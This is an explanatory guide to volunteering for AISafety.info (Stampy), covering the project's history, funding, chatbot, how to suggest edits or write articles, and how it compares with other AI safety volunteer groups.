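# Volunteering for AISafety.info (Stampy) as a way into AI safety

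## What AISafety.info is and what help it takes now

AISafety.info is a free website of questions and answers about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Its founder, Rob Miles, has drawn millions of views with his YouTube videos about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He left a PhD in 2011 to do this work, according to Shapira in the August 2025 interview *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. Volunteers and a few paid editors have written the site's articles, and volunteer programmers have worked on its software.

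The project still uses its older name, Stampy, for its mascot and chatbot. Older documents also use the name for a Discord bot and for the wiki that came before the present site.

### Scope, policy and readers

According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site covers only dangers on the scale of human extinction from future AI systems that can outsmart people and are "misaligned", meaning that they act in ways their designers and users did not intend. It does not cover job losses or biased software. It also excludes cases like a terrorist getting an obedient AI to help design a weapon, because there the AI is doing what its user wants. Someone who cares mostly about those problems will find little to work on here.

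The team says it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction without advocating any particular policy. Articles should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and represent all the major positions where researchers disagree, which the team says is often.

This neutrality covers policy but not the risk itself. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* sets out to "build a case for" existential risk from AI. The March 2026 home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, opened with a warning that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction, and one of its first links read "I need more arguments". "AI safety researchers in general" are also mostly people who chose the field because they take the danger seriously. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* does point readers to a separate list of arguments that AI safety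 might matter less than its supporters think. Still, a volunteer who believes the worry is overblown would be editing a text whose conclusion they reject.

The team first hoped to serve everyone, from beginners to people with objections to people looking for a research project. By 2025 it focused more on the general public. In *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, melissasamworth (2025) described two uses for the site. People who work on other causes wanted an overview that was not too technical or too long. People already worried about AI wanted a link to send to friends, because they found the subject tiring to explain and easy to get wrong.

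Writing for such readers is mostly distillation, which means rewriting scattered or difficult research as a short, accurate explanation for a chosen reader. For example, one of the site's recent articles answers the question "What is a representation theorem?" Representation theorems, which come from decision theory, give the conditions under which a person ranks gambles as if by expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. The full proofs take pages of mathematics, so the distiller has to decide how much of that a newcomer needs to follow an argument about AI, and explain that part accurately.

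AISafety.info is easy to confuse with AISafety.com, a partner site with separate contact people. AISafety.com is a directory of funders, advisors, newsletters and projects that need volunteers. Its front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, directs people to AISafety.info to learn what AI safety is. The difference matters to volunteers because the clearest current statement of the help AISafety.info needs is on AISafety.com.

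### From Discord bot to public introductions

Little documentation of the earliest stage survives. Longterm Wiki's *Stampy / AISafety.info*, a secondary source to use with some care, describes a bot that relayed YouTube comments to Discord and a system for voting on the quality of answers. The voting worked somewhat like PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, in that endorsements counted for more when they came from people who were already well endorsed.

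The project is at least as old as 2021. In AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding bid from 2023, the team credits a community manager known as plex with holding the project together for the previous two and a half years. The present site came later, as a more presentable front for the same material: *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, one of a monthly series of forum threads for beginners' questions, introduces aisafety.info as Stampy's "professional-looking face". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.)

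Volunteers did structural work in this period as well as writing. Mateusz Bagiński, whose account appears in AISafety.info's *Volunteer*, joined in September 2022 with some software skills and, when he had time, volunteered several hours a week over the following year. He improved the chatbot and moved all the articles into Google Docs. Because of that move, newcomers can now comment on the document behind any article.

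AISafety.info publicly announced its soft launch on 5 October 2023, according to *AI Safety Public Materials*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong. The announcement, *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft, after two rounds of a paid writing program called the distillation fellowship. The team asked two forums for criticism first and planned a later "hard launch" with a video for Miles's much larger YouTube audience.

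At about that time the site had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, according to a comment on the AISafety.info bid by Steven Kaas, who led the fellows. He added that the figure was weak evidence about the longer term. The bid also describes how the project could fail. The articles might never become good enough for a full launch. They might also do harm, either because views common among AI safety researchers turn out to be wrong, or because readers come away convinced that AI will be powerful but miss how hard it is to control.

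The next large writing project was a pair of introductions for the general public. AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, posted on 5 May 2025, asked for criticism of both. The short one is a self-contained narrative for people who will read only one article, and takes about 16 minutes. The long one has 14 articles in four groups. Each takes three to five minutes to read, or about an hour in total. It argues that AI far smarter than people may come soon, that such systems may end up opposed to us, that the consequences could include extinction, and that humanity has no real plan. The team expected between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, and said Miles was making a video to go with the articles.

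It is unclear whether that video ever appeared. In January 2025, a 12-minute script for the home page was still open for comment, with filming planned for "soon". In May, Miles was working on a video, perhaps the same one. A later funding appeal still lists a video with Miles among the unfinished projects. The home page's text did not mention a video in March 2026, though Miles could have released it on his own channel. The hard launch depended on a video for his audience, so it is also unclear whether that launch took place.

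The number of articles has barely changed in the meantime. The site had roughly 300 answers according to the 2023 bid, and "300+" according to the later series of articles that the team reposted for comment. Two years of work seem to have gone mostly into rewriting and the new introductions, and many of those hundreds of drafts were probably never published.

### The chatbot

The site also has a chatbot for questions that no article answers. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot shows a human-written answer when one exists. Otherwise, it searches a curated collection of AI safety writing for relevant passages, has a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) summarize them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The links let readers check the answer, which is important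 because the model sometimes makes things up.

When a volunteer corrects an article, they also correct the chatbot's answer for anyone who asks the question that article covers.

The chatbot grew out of AlignmentSearch, an earlier tool from a group called AI Alignment McGill, and draws on the Alignment Research Dataset, a regularly updated collection of writing on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In March 2026, AISafety.com's list of *Volunteer projects* described the dataset as active but in need of a maintainer. If nobody maintains it, the chatbot will presumably get worse at answering questions about recent research, even if the articles are kept current.

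### Money and staff

The project has run on small grants. By the time of the 2023 bid, it had received around $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both funders of work on catastrophic risks, all for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay for software development, so the developers did what they could in their free time. The fellows received stipends and worked remotely in a group of five to ten.

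Funding later got much tighter. *Keep Stampy Alive*, AISafety.info's appeal on a donations website, begins "Stampy is about to die". The team said it usually spent about $12,000 a month but was now spending $6,000, with a "skeleton crew". It asked for $40,000, which it said would last three to four months. That estimate assumes the usual rate of spending, since the money would last more than six months at $6,000 a month, so the team was asking for enough to get back to normal. In May 2026 the page showed $395 raised, enough for about two days at the reduced budget.

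The appeal is hard to interpret because it has no date. It promises to finish a video with Miles, and the script was still open for comment in January 2025, which suggests the appeal dates from 2025 or later, but this is a guess. The $395 covers only gifts to one fundraiser and would not include a grant, so it doesn't show how the project is funded overall. AISafety.info operates under Ashgro, an American charity, and its home page still had a donation link in March 2026.

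Somebody was still working on AISafety.info in early 2026. The home page was online on 20 March with a three-minute survey to help the team set its priorities, and AISafety.com listed the project as active on 24 March. The site's article on representation theorems appears in a third-party news feed, *Your personalised AI Safety research feed*, with the date 26 February 2026. That date could belong to a revision, and one article is weak evidence of regular publishing.

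### What the project asks of volunteers

The most specific request for volunteers is on AISafety.com's list, last updated on 24 March 2026. AISafety.info is "currently seeking volunteers to provide suggestions to articles", through the Google Doc link in each article. The contact is an editor who goes by Algon. The entry includes no request for new articles, programmers or anyone to run anything.

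The project used to seek much more help than that. In an earlier answer on its site, the team invited would-be volunteers to write and edit articles and to share drafts on Discord for comment. The team also held weekend write-a-thons and had openings for people like Bagiński who could rebuild part of the system.

Some of the broader invitations are still up. In March 2026, the home page had links labeled "Write" and "Code" and a link to the Discord server. AISafety.info's *How can I contribute to AI safety as a volunteer?*, in a copy from June 2026, suggests "writing or providing feedback for this website" but puts this third, after AISafety.com's list of projects and introductory calls run by two other volunteer groups. The site's own page on volunteering, in a copy from December 2025, also sends people elsewhere for advice and openings, although the volunteer it profiles worked on AISafety.info.

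Where these disagree, the March list deserves more weight. It is dated, names a person and describes one definite task, whereas a link in a page footer can stay up for years after the help is no longer needed. The narrower request also suits a team with half its old budget, because an editor can accept or reject a suggested change to one paragraph in minutes, while checking and reworking a stranger's full draft can take hours. Larger contributions are still possible, but before starting a whole article or working on the code, a volunteer should ask Algon or the Discord server whether anyone has time to review it.

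## How to make a first contribution

The easiest way to start is to suggest a change to an article already on the site. This takes a few minutes, needs no permission, and is the only kind of help that AISafety.info was clearly asking for in 2026. Editing drafts, writing whole articles and working on the code all take longer, and most of the instructions for writers date from 2023.

### Suggesting a change

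Each article links to the Google Doc that holds its text. In 2023 the link was an edit button in the article's corner. Anyone who opens the document can comment or suggest a change, which appears beside the old wording until an editor accepts or rejects it. Software copies the text into Coda, an online database from which the site loads its articles. According to StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the instructions for the site's programmers, the text comes from Google Docs so that visitors can make suggestions and editors can review them.

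At its soft launch in October 2023, AISafety.info listed the feedback it wanted in rough order of priority. Factual and logical errors came first, especially ones that are not obvious, followed by missing information, passages that are hard to understand, ideas for making articles more engaging, and finally new questions.

A newcomer can point out confusing passages, which the editors may miss because they have known the subject too long to read it as a beginner would. Newcomers will rarely catch subtle errors about AI, but someone with expertise in a neighboring field can check the articles that touch on that field. The team also invited specialists to advise it on a call.

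An editor can deal with a suggestion quickly if checking it takes no research. The volunteer should propose exact wording, link to the source of any new fact, and explain in a sentence what is wrong with the old text. Changes to links may be safer as comments, because a bug once made some suggested link text show up on the live site, according to AISafety.info's document for testing its formatting. It is unclear whether anyone has fixed the bug.

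### Example: an unclear sentence

After the soft launch, a reader who was "not an expert in AI" offered to help with clarity and started at the top of the section for newcomers. Its first sentence was "In recent years, we've seen AI systems grow increasingly capable." The reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The next sentence was about AI soon reaching superhuman skill in many areas, and the reader asked how. They added that these questions didn't matter if the site was for people who already knew the basics.

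The team called this a helpful type of feedback. It replied that an overview can leave gaps or get too long, and that this one could probably use a bit more text and some links. The reader also disliked that glossary terms had a dotted underline every time they appeared. The team was less sure about that complaint, since someone who meets a term halfway down the page may not realize that an earlier mention had a definition.

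The reader quoted particular sentences and gave the question each one raises for a beginner, so the team could see the problem immediately. The reader did not need to know the answers to do this. Another reader complained about "random" tabs on the site, and the team had to ask for an example before it could tell whether there was a bug.

The first reader's comment would have been even easier to use if it had included a replacement sentence, such as "AI systems can now drive cars, hold conversations and predict the structures of proteins." The site's 2025 introduction has a similar list of abilities, though the list may be unrelated to the comment.

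### Example: an outdated claim

An introductory article by AISafety.info on the speed of AI progress mentions Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of problems from various fields that are hard even for experts. The copy on LessWrong describes AI progress on the test as "only modest" as of April 2025, which is now badly out of date.

The volunteer should first open the article on the site, because copies on forums can be older. For example, AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* includes a forecast from Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's predictions. As of July 2025, the forecast's median date for the first general AI system was 2033. A forum copy of the article still has the June 2024 figure, 2031. A volunteer working from that copy would be correcting a figure the editors had already updated.

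If the claim about the exam is still on the site, the next step is to find up-to-date scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a newer score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives 53% as the highest score, but that figure is outdated. It belongs to an earlier model, which refused to answer 9% of the questions.

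The volunteer could then suggest this replacement:

> In early 2025, the best AI system scored 8% on this test. In November 2026, a newer one scored 74% using tools.

In a comment on the edit, the volunteer would link to both sources and explain that "only modest" no longer holds. The words "with the help of tools" need to stay, because a system that can search the web or run code has an advantage over one that can't. The dates should also stay, so that readers can see how old the figures are. An editor would have little reason to refuse the change, since the new numbers support the article's point about fast progress better than the old sentence did.

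Volunteers should comment on some outdated passages instead of rewriting them. The article on expert forecasts ends with the observation that forecasts have generally been getting shorter, yet the Metaculus date is two years later in the newer copy than in the older one. One forecast does not refute a general trend, so the volunteer should point out the mismatch and let an editor decide. The article also includes a researcher's 2024 estimate of a 45% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, and will soon need a note on what happened.

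The site's list of other introductions to AI safety is another good place to look. According to AISafety.info, some are over five years old, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has little on modern deep learning. A volunteer who has read something newer and better could suggest adding it.

### Editing a draft with others

In 2023 a volunteer could find unpublished drafts through the site's search box. If no live article matched, clicking "I'm asking something else" brought up the drafts, each with an edit button. Volunteers discussed drafts on Discord, commented on each other's documents and sometimes worked through them on calls.

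AISafety.com's *In-person AI safety communities*, which also covers online groups, described the Discord server as "very active" in April 2026 and mentioned discussion of AISafety.info's content and development. Most of that activity could be general talk about AI, so it is weak evidence that people still edit drafts together. It makes sense to start by asking on the server which drafts an editor hopes to publish soon, because improving a draft that nobody plans to finish won't help readers.

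It helps to read the whole document before commenting. Each document also has related questions, other phrasings of the same question, and a "Scratchpad" for notes that stay off the site, all below the article. For example, the notes in the document for AISafety.info's statement of its scope include a plan for a separate article on who writes and funds the site. Someone who skipped them might spend time explaining that this information is missing.

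### Writing a whole article

The fullest instructions are in the guide that AISafety.info wrote for participants in its June 2023 write-a-thon, a weekend event for writing and editing articles. The procedure was roughly this:

1. Choose a question. Participants could take one from a short list of suggestions, or from the full list on Coda if its status was "Not started", "In progress" or "Bulletpoint sketch". They could also propose a new one after asking on Discord whether it suited the site.
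2. Open the question's Google Doc and check that nobody has claimed it or worked on it much recently. If it holds only an old draft, move that into the Scratchpad and start over. If there is no document, ask for one on Discord.
3. Claim the question in a shared table and in a comment on the document.
4. Write an answer, usually a few paragraphs with links to outside sources. Links to the site's other articles were optional, since the editors could add them later.
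5. Start a thread in the #editing channel on Discord and tag @feedback to get comments.
6. After a lot of feedback, and once highly confident in the article, tag @reviewer.

According to StampyAI, Coda and the Google Docs were still part of the system in January 2026. The claims table and the two Discord tags appear only in the 2023 instructions, and it is unclear whether anyone still responds to them. A would-be author should therefore find a willing reviewer before step 1. AISafety.info also advises volunteers generally to take on only tasks they have the time and motivation to finish. This matters most at step 3, because an abandoned claim can deter others from answering the question.

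The guide links to separate style guidelines and recommends existing articles as models. The site's rules on scope and neutrality also apply, so writers have to present major positions fairly, even ones they find weak. Writers release their text under a permissive license that lets others reuse it.

The 2023 guide allowed participants to write a first draft with a language model if they marked the draft with a comment and took responsibility for anything the model made up. The team told them not to try this unless they knew the subject well enough to spot such errors. The guide recommended AlignmentSearch, the chatbot's predecessor, and warned that some team members could see the questions people typed into it.

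AISafety.info does not seem to have announced a newer rule, so a volunteer should ask before submitting AI-written text and say which parts a model wrote. The reasoning behind the old rule still applies. An editor can now get a fluent draft from a model in a minute, so a volunteer who submits one unchecked mostly gives the editor more to check. Volunteers are more useful when they read the sources and check whether the draft is right.

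### The write-a-thons

AISafety.info held three write-a-thons in 2023, on 16–19 June, 25–28 August and 6–9 October. Each ran from Friday morning to Monday morning, UTC. Participants worked on their own schedules and talked on Discord and in Gather, a virtual meeting space. People who were busy during an event could use another three days beforehand. AISafety.info organized the June event with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons.

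The top four participants at each event won $1,000, $600, $300 and $100. A fifth prize of $200 went to a random serious entry in June and a random serious entrant in August, according to *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon Aug 25-28* (Siao, 2023). For the October event, AISafety.info (2023) offered the fifth prize to the participant who was most helpful to others.

That change fits how the team judged the events. Each article had one main author, who had the final say over it during the weekend, while others commented and suggested changes. The June guide tentatively based the prizes on everything a person wrote as main author, plus other authors' opinions of who helped them. In August and October the main criteria were good articles and valuable edits to articles in progress. Someone could therefore do well partly by improving other people's work, which also counted in applications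 for the paid fellowships.

The June organizers mostly did not try to publish articles during the weekend. This let people write without waiting for approval, but left the editors with more drafts to finish afterwards.

There is no sign of another AISafety.info write-a-thon after October 2023, and the AISafety.com Hackathon 2026 was for the separate directory site. There is therefore little reason to delay a first contribution in the hope of another write-a-thon with prizes.

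### Working on the code

Programmers start by posting in the #stampy-dev channel on Discord. The code is public and free to reuse. The instructions for programmers were last updated in January 2026, much more recently than those for writers. The site uses TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that catches some mistakes before the program runs, and the Remix web framework.

To run a copy of the site, a volunteer downloads the code, sets up a free account with the hosting company Cloudflare, and asks on Discord for access to the project's Coda database. They then create a token, a kind of password for programs, that can read the database but not change it. StampyAI also explains how to get tokens that can write to the database, but there is no test version, so a mistake made with one affects the live site. A beginner is better off with the read-only token unless their task requires write access.

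Programmers run the tests and the automatic formatter before submitting a change. A small bug fix is a better first project than a redesign, partly because AISafety.com's March 2026 entry for the project did not request programmers. People who can't code can report problems with the interface. One reader suggested that the page scroll after a click to show the full answer, and another sent exact font and spacing changes for the chatbot, with before-and-after pictures.

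### What goes wrong

Duplicated work, such as a second draft on the same question or a correction somebody has already made, is the easiest failure to prevent. Articles with different titles can also overlap. The document about the site's scope, for example, has a note saying it is similar to "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?" Searching for several phrasings of the question and reading the existing comments will catch most duplication. If two people have already started, they should combine their drafts under one author.

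Confident errors are harder to spot because they read like correct sentences. Warning signs include a precise number with no source and a link to a page that does not support the claim. The volunteer should open every source, including any supplied by a language model, and find the relevant passage. A volunteer who suspects an error but cannot confirm it helps more by saying so in a comment than by rewriting the text.

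Some volunteers make many small changes to suit their own taste, and an editor has to decide on each one. If a volunteer can't say what a reader would misunderstand in the original sentence, it is better to leave it alone. If an editor rejects a change that was mostly about style, it is rarely worth arguing.

Volunteers lose the most time when they finish a draft that nobody reviews. The site already had a large backlog of drafts in 2023, and the team has since shrunk. It helps to show an editor an outline or first paragraph before writing the rest, and to ask one person a specific question instead of asking a whole channel for thoughts. If a request for feedback gets no response and a polite reminder is still unanswered after a couple of weeks, the volunteer can publish the draft on a blog or forum, which a permissive license does not prevent, and go back to suggesting small changes.

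## How it compares with other volunteer work

Suggesting an edit to AISafety.info takes minutes and needs no application. Most other AI safety groups want volunteers for a few hours a week over several months, and some offer training or a supervisor in return. The easiest place to find these groups is AISafety.com's list of volunteer projects, although some listed projects may have no work for newcomers.

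### The AISafety.com list

According to AISafety.com's *About us*, the site has one full-time and one part-time employee, plus more than 30 volunteers. It runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Søren Elverlin leads the project, Bryce Robertson manages it and Melissa Samworth designs it. Some of the same people have worked on AISafety.info. Samworth posted the request for comments on its video script, and plex, AISafety.com's founder and advisor, kept AISafety.info going in its early years.

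Robertson also leads Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit and volunteer community that supports online field-building projects, including AISafety.com. Field-building means helping a research field grow by means other than research, such as directories, courses and advice.

Each entry on *Volunteer projects* has a short description, a contact and a status. A copy from late April 2026 has 34 entries, of which 17 are active, 14 are seeking an owner and 3 are paused.

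An active project may not need more people. Five of the 17 active entries mention no task for volunteers. Two more, the Alignment Research Dataset and a chatbot called Stampede, need someone to take over, which is a lot to ask of a newcomer.

"Seeking owner" means someone has proposed an idea but nobody is carrying it out. Six of these 14 ideas come from one organization, the Center for Existential Safety, including a website ranking the most likely ways to die and a network of off-grid living spaces. A few of the 14 are much smaller, such as a searchable list of quotes from notable people who support AI safety. A newcomer who adopts one of these ideas becomes its founder, usually with no colleagues to learn from.

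Paused projects are mostly worth considering if the idea is unusually appealing. For example, the founder of TRecursive, a set of interactive maps of AI safety research, no longer has time for it and wants someone to continue it independently.

The statuses can be months old. Under Robertson's published maintenance schedule, the team checks the whole list every three months and asks the owners of active projects for an update every six. The date at the top of the list doesn't reliably show how current it is. Copies of *Volunteer projects* from late March and late April are both dated 24 March 2026, but the later one has four fewer entries. One of the missing entries was an active project that needed help with social media.

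### Six alternatives

The table compares AISafety.info with six other options. AI Safety Quest advises people who are new to the field. On *AI-Plans.com*, users criticize proposals for aligning advanced AI with human intentions. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) works on national policy and describes its volunteer roles in *Volunteering*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of AGI. The other two are AISafety.com and the dataset behind AISafety.info's chatbot.

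| Option | Task | Time | Requirements | Supervision | Visible output | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info | Suggest changes to articles | Minutes per edit | None | An editor accepts or rejects each change | Better text on a public site | Requested suggestions in March 2026 |
| AISafety.com | User testing, promotion, development | Varies by project | Vary by task | Small core team | Changes to a public directory | Planned a hackathon for September 2026 |
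| AI Safety Quest | Advise newcomers on video calls | At least 3 hours a week for 6 months | Good listening and coaching; no AI safety expertise | Training in advising | Little, since the calls are one-to-one | Sought advisors in autumn 2025 and other help in March 2026 |
| AI Plans | Critique alignment plans | Flexible for critiques | Enough knowledge to assess a plan | Votes from other users | Public critiques with scores | Ran a research program in summer 2025; sought critics in March 2026 |
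| Alignment Research Dataset | Maintain the software that collects texts | Open-ended | Python and databases | Unclear | Public code and data | Needed a maintainer in March 2026 |
| AIGS Canada | Policy, events, communications and more | A few hours a week | Citizens or residents of Canada | Team leaders, many of them volunteers | White papers, events, a policy course | Sought volunteers in 2026 |
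| PauseAI | Welcome members, write, edit video or code | 2–5 hours a week for 3 months | Vary by role; software volunteers can learn on the job | A paid staff member is responsible for each team | Newsletters, videos, website features | Had vacancies in February 2026 |

Over a full term, these weekly hours add up to at least 78 at AI Safety Quest and 26 to 65 at PauseAI. Someone could make dozens of suggestions to AISafety.info in that time but would get less practice working in a team.

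AISafety.com is the closest alternative. As on AISafety.info, the smallest task is a correction, and each page has buttons for suggesting a listing and reporting errors. Volunteers there check facts about organizations, such as whether a course still exists, while volunteers on AISafety.info check explanations and arguments. Newcomers are also well suited to user testing, because they don't yet know where anything is on the site.

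The best chance to work alongside the AISafety.com team is its yearly hackathon. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* invited designers, developers, project managers and people who could promote the site to spend four days in Blackpool, England, with free accommodation and meals. Participants choose their projects on the first day and work in small teams. Applications for 2026 closed in August, so the next one is probably in 2027.

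AI Safety Quest suits people who prefer talking to writing. An advisor holds one to four half-hour calls a week, helps each person choose next steps, and puts them in touch with others who have similar interests. The minimum commitment is three hours a week, which leaves time for scheduling and learning about the field. Most advisors are not experts in AI safety, but experience of a difficult career change helps, and a complete beginner would do better to book a call as an advisee first. The group's fundraising page also describes virtual office hours and "Quest Parties", where people form teams to learn or work together. In March 2026 the group listed openings for a webmaster, a social media manager and a volunteer recruiter but not for advisors, so an applicant should ask which roles are open.

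AI Plans gives volunteers the most direct contact with research. Users write critiques that describe a plan's strengths or vulnerabilities, and other users vote on the critiques. A plan's score is the total points for its strength critiques minus the total for its vulnerability critiques. Votes from trusted users count for more, much as they did in Stampy's old system. Newcomers get feedback from the votes, but they can't tell from a vote what is wrong with an argument, and popular critiques can be mistaken.

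The group has since moved toward organized research. In early 2025 it ran a week-long hackathon on testing AI systems' values, according to AI Plans' *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, and that summer it ran a five-week research program. *Sponsorships*, an AI Plans planning document, lists the program's requirements as ten hours a week and a background in a field such as mathematics, neuroscience or machine learning. It also reports 298 applications and 11 volunteer organizers. AI Plans' *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* came with an invitation to join the team, so a newcomer without that background could apply to help organize such a program instead.

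Maintaining the Alignment Research Dataset is a job for a programmer who can work alone. StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* describes software that goes through each source, such as a blog or forum, skips the items it already has, and saves the text, title, authors and date of each new one in a database. A separate command converts the articles into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a program can find relevant passages. The maintainer has to keep all of this running and manage accounts with several outside services.

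A programmer can try the work by adding one missing source, which may take only a new entry in an existing file if the software already handles a similar one. The code is also useful to people outside the project. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum post about a database of research papers, describes using the code as a starting point for adding blogs and forum posts.

### Policy and campaigns

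AIGS Canada lets people increase their commitment gradually. "Explorers" join its online community and events without regular duties. "Supporters" work a few hours a week on small projects and can list the role on LinkedIn after two months. The group recruits team leaders from its supporters.

Supervision is the weak point at AIGS Canada, which reports more than 700 volunteer sign-ups and one underpaid staff member in a 2026 account of its history. The person who manages the volunteers is also a volunteer. Even the best volunteers have only a few hours a week or leave when they find a job, so several people often share one piece of work. A volunteer should expect to keep a project moving without many reminders.

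The work can reach policymakers. AIGS Canada has held dozens of meetings with parliamentarians and officials, and it received six invitations to testify at committee hearings after its 2025 white paper. It also reports that the government adopted the top recommendation from each of its 2023 and 2024 papers. This is good evidence that the recommendations were realistic, but weaker evidence that the papers caused the decisions.

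Campaign groups usually have more staff to direct volunteers. At PauseAI, an experienced volunteer may lead a team day to day, while a paid employee is responsible for it. PauseAI US has sought local group leaders for five to ten hours a week, preferably people who know something about AI governance. It has also offered a summer internship with regular workshops, which would suit a student who wants more structure.

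Humans in Control (2026) is a newer American group that wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. In its announcement, the group said it was too early to tell whether volunteers would stay or whether their teams could continue without close direction. It planned a national day of presentations for 14 November 2026. A prospective volunteer could ask how many presentations took place and what the local teams are doing now.

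These groups all advocate policies, while AISafety.info tries not to favor any. PauseAI wants AGI development to stop until there are international safety agreements, and Humans in Control wants a verifiable agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. AIGS Canada is nonpartisan but recommends particular laws and spending. Someone who is unsure whether a pause would help can easily correct an article about AI risk, but would find it harder to ask a stranger to support a pause. Their name might also stay attached to the campaign after they changed their mind.

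### Checking a listing before committing

A volunteer should first check when the project last produced something, such as a newsletter or article for a writing group, or a code change for a software project. It also helps to check whether the project has recently accepted work from outsiders, because an active founder may still never review other people's contributions.

The next step is to write to the contact and ask for one small task and a named reviewer. A message could be as short as this:

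> I know Python and have about four hours next week. Is there one task I could finish in that time, and who would review it?

A reply that gives a specific task and a person's name is a good sign. If the contact can only suggest joining a chat server and looking around, the project may not be ready for volunteers, even if the reply is friendly.

AED's monthly call shows why this is worth doing. People used the call to find projects or pitch their own, and a December 2025 copy of AISafety.info's volunteer page recommended it. AISafety.com had marked the call as paused by late March 2026 and removed the entry by late April. Yet a June copy of another AISafety.info article still suggested joining an AED call. A newcomer could ask Robertson whether the calls have restarted and, if they haven't, suggest removing the recommendation, which would be a useful first edit to AISafety.info.

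Stampede is a framework for chatbots that can work on several servers and services at once. AISafety.com lists it as active, but a secondary source dates its last code change to September 2024. Both could be right, since the project is also listed as needing a new developer to take over. A programmer should check the date in the code repository, then ask the contact, Matt Wilson, whether members of Rob Miles's Discord server still want the features he had planned. Stampede uses Elixir, a fairly uncommon programming language, so it may be hard to find a reviewer.

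An old date can also make a project look less active than it is. AISafety.com describes the Alignment Research Dataset as collecting new material regularly, but in April 2025 plex's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, showed that the public copy had last changed on 16 November 2023. The file history in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* fits that date. However, the software saves articles to a separate database first, so the chatbot's data could be newer than the public copy. Before working on an update, a volunteer could ask the contact, Olivier Coutu, whether the data is out of date.

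### Which option suits whom

A writer can start with AISafety.info, because the first edit takes little effort and an editor will judge it. Someone who works better with deadlines might prefer PauseAI's monthly newsletter, if they agree with the campaign. There are also short-term roles. In *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment*, Q16 PBC sought writers for a report on AI capabilities in the third quarter of 2026, and it may need more for later editions. At Frankfurt AI Safety, volunteers worked on explainers and other projects from April to December 2026, with mentoring from experienced professionals.

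For most programmers, AISafety.com or PauseAI's software team is a better place to start than the dataset or Stampede, because those teams have other people to work with. PauseAI doesn't require web development experience and is happy for volunteers to use language models. The dataset makes more sense for an experienced programmer who wants to be in charge of a project and can keep maintaining it after the interesting problems are solved.

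People who want to organize have the widest choice. AI Safety Quest is best for those who like one-to-one conversations, and PauseAI US or Humans in Control for those who want to build a local group. In spring 2025, the AI Safety Awareness Foundation also wanted volunteers to help run public workshops by booking venues, advertising events and approaching unions, churches and libraries. Anyone interested would need to check whether it still runs them.

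AIGS Canada is the strongest option here for someone interested in policy, provided they are Canadian or live in Canada. Elsewhere, the campaign groups offer contact with politics but less work on the details of legislation. Politicians on AI Safety, a nonpartisan website that tracks candidates' positions, would suit someone who prefers research to campaigning, but AISafety.com lists it as paused. The project was looking for researchers and web developers, so it may be worth asking its contact, Liam Robins, whether a volunteer could help restart it.

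## What the work does for skills, fit and job prospects

Volunteers for AISafety.info may hope to learn about AI safety, test their fit for the work, and build career capital. A test of fit is a short, low-commitment trial in which they find out whether they are good at this kind of work and want to continue. Career capital means the contacts, credentials and evidence of ability that make later jobs easier to get. People don't always get all three benefits. Someone can learn a lot from writing an article that no employer ever reads, and a few weeks of editing are worthwhile if they keep someone from taking a writing job they would have hated.

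### Learning by contributing

AISafety.info called distillation "a great on-ramp for aspiring researchers" when it announced its first paid writing fellowship. It said writers would get encouragement and feedback from other learners, and that the prospect of a large audience would motivate them. For the August 2023 write-a-thon, AISafety.info (2023) described helping the site as "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning that newcomers can contribute something useful without a big commitment.

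The phrase comes from *Situated Learning* (1991), a book by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger. They argued that people learn a trade by doing small but real parts of it among people already good at it. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and only later moved on to cutting the cloth, where mistakes cost more. By contrast, apprentice meat cutters in American supermarkets learned little about cutting meat because they worked at a wrapping station where they couldn't watch the skilled cutters.

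In 2023, AISafety.info's volunteers could write alongside other people on Discord, with an experienced editor online throughout the write-a-thon. A volunteer in 2026 who comments on a Google Doc, and finds out only whether an editor accepted the change, has less chance to learn from experienced people. They will learn more if they ask why an editor rejected a change.

In one small trial, four students who were very new to AI each spent three hours a week for six weeks, 72 hours between them, writing and organizing answers for Stampy's old wiki. They came from EA NTNU, a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The students reported that this way of learning was more engaging, and therefore more effective, because they put more into it.

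However, nobody tested what the students knew before and after, and no comparison group spent the same hours on a course. The students also worked in the same room as their group every week, which may explain some of their enjoyment. The trial is decent evidence that beginners can do the work and like it, but very weak evidence that they learn more than they would by reading.

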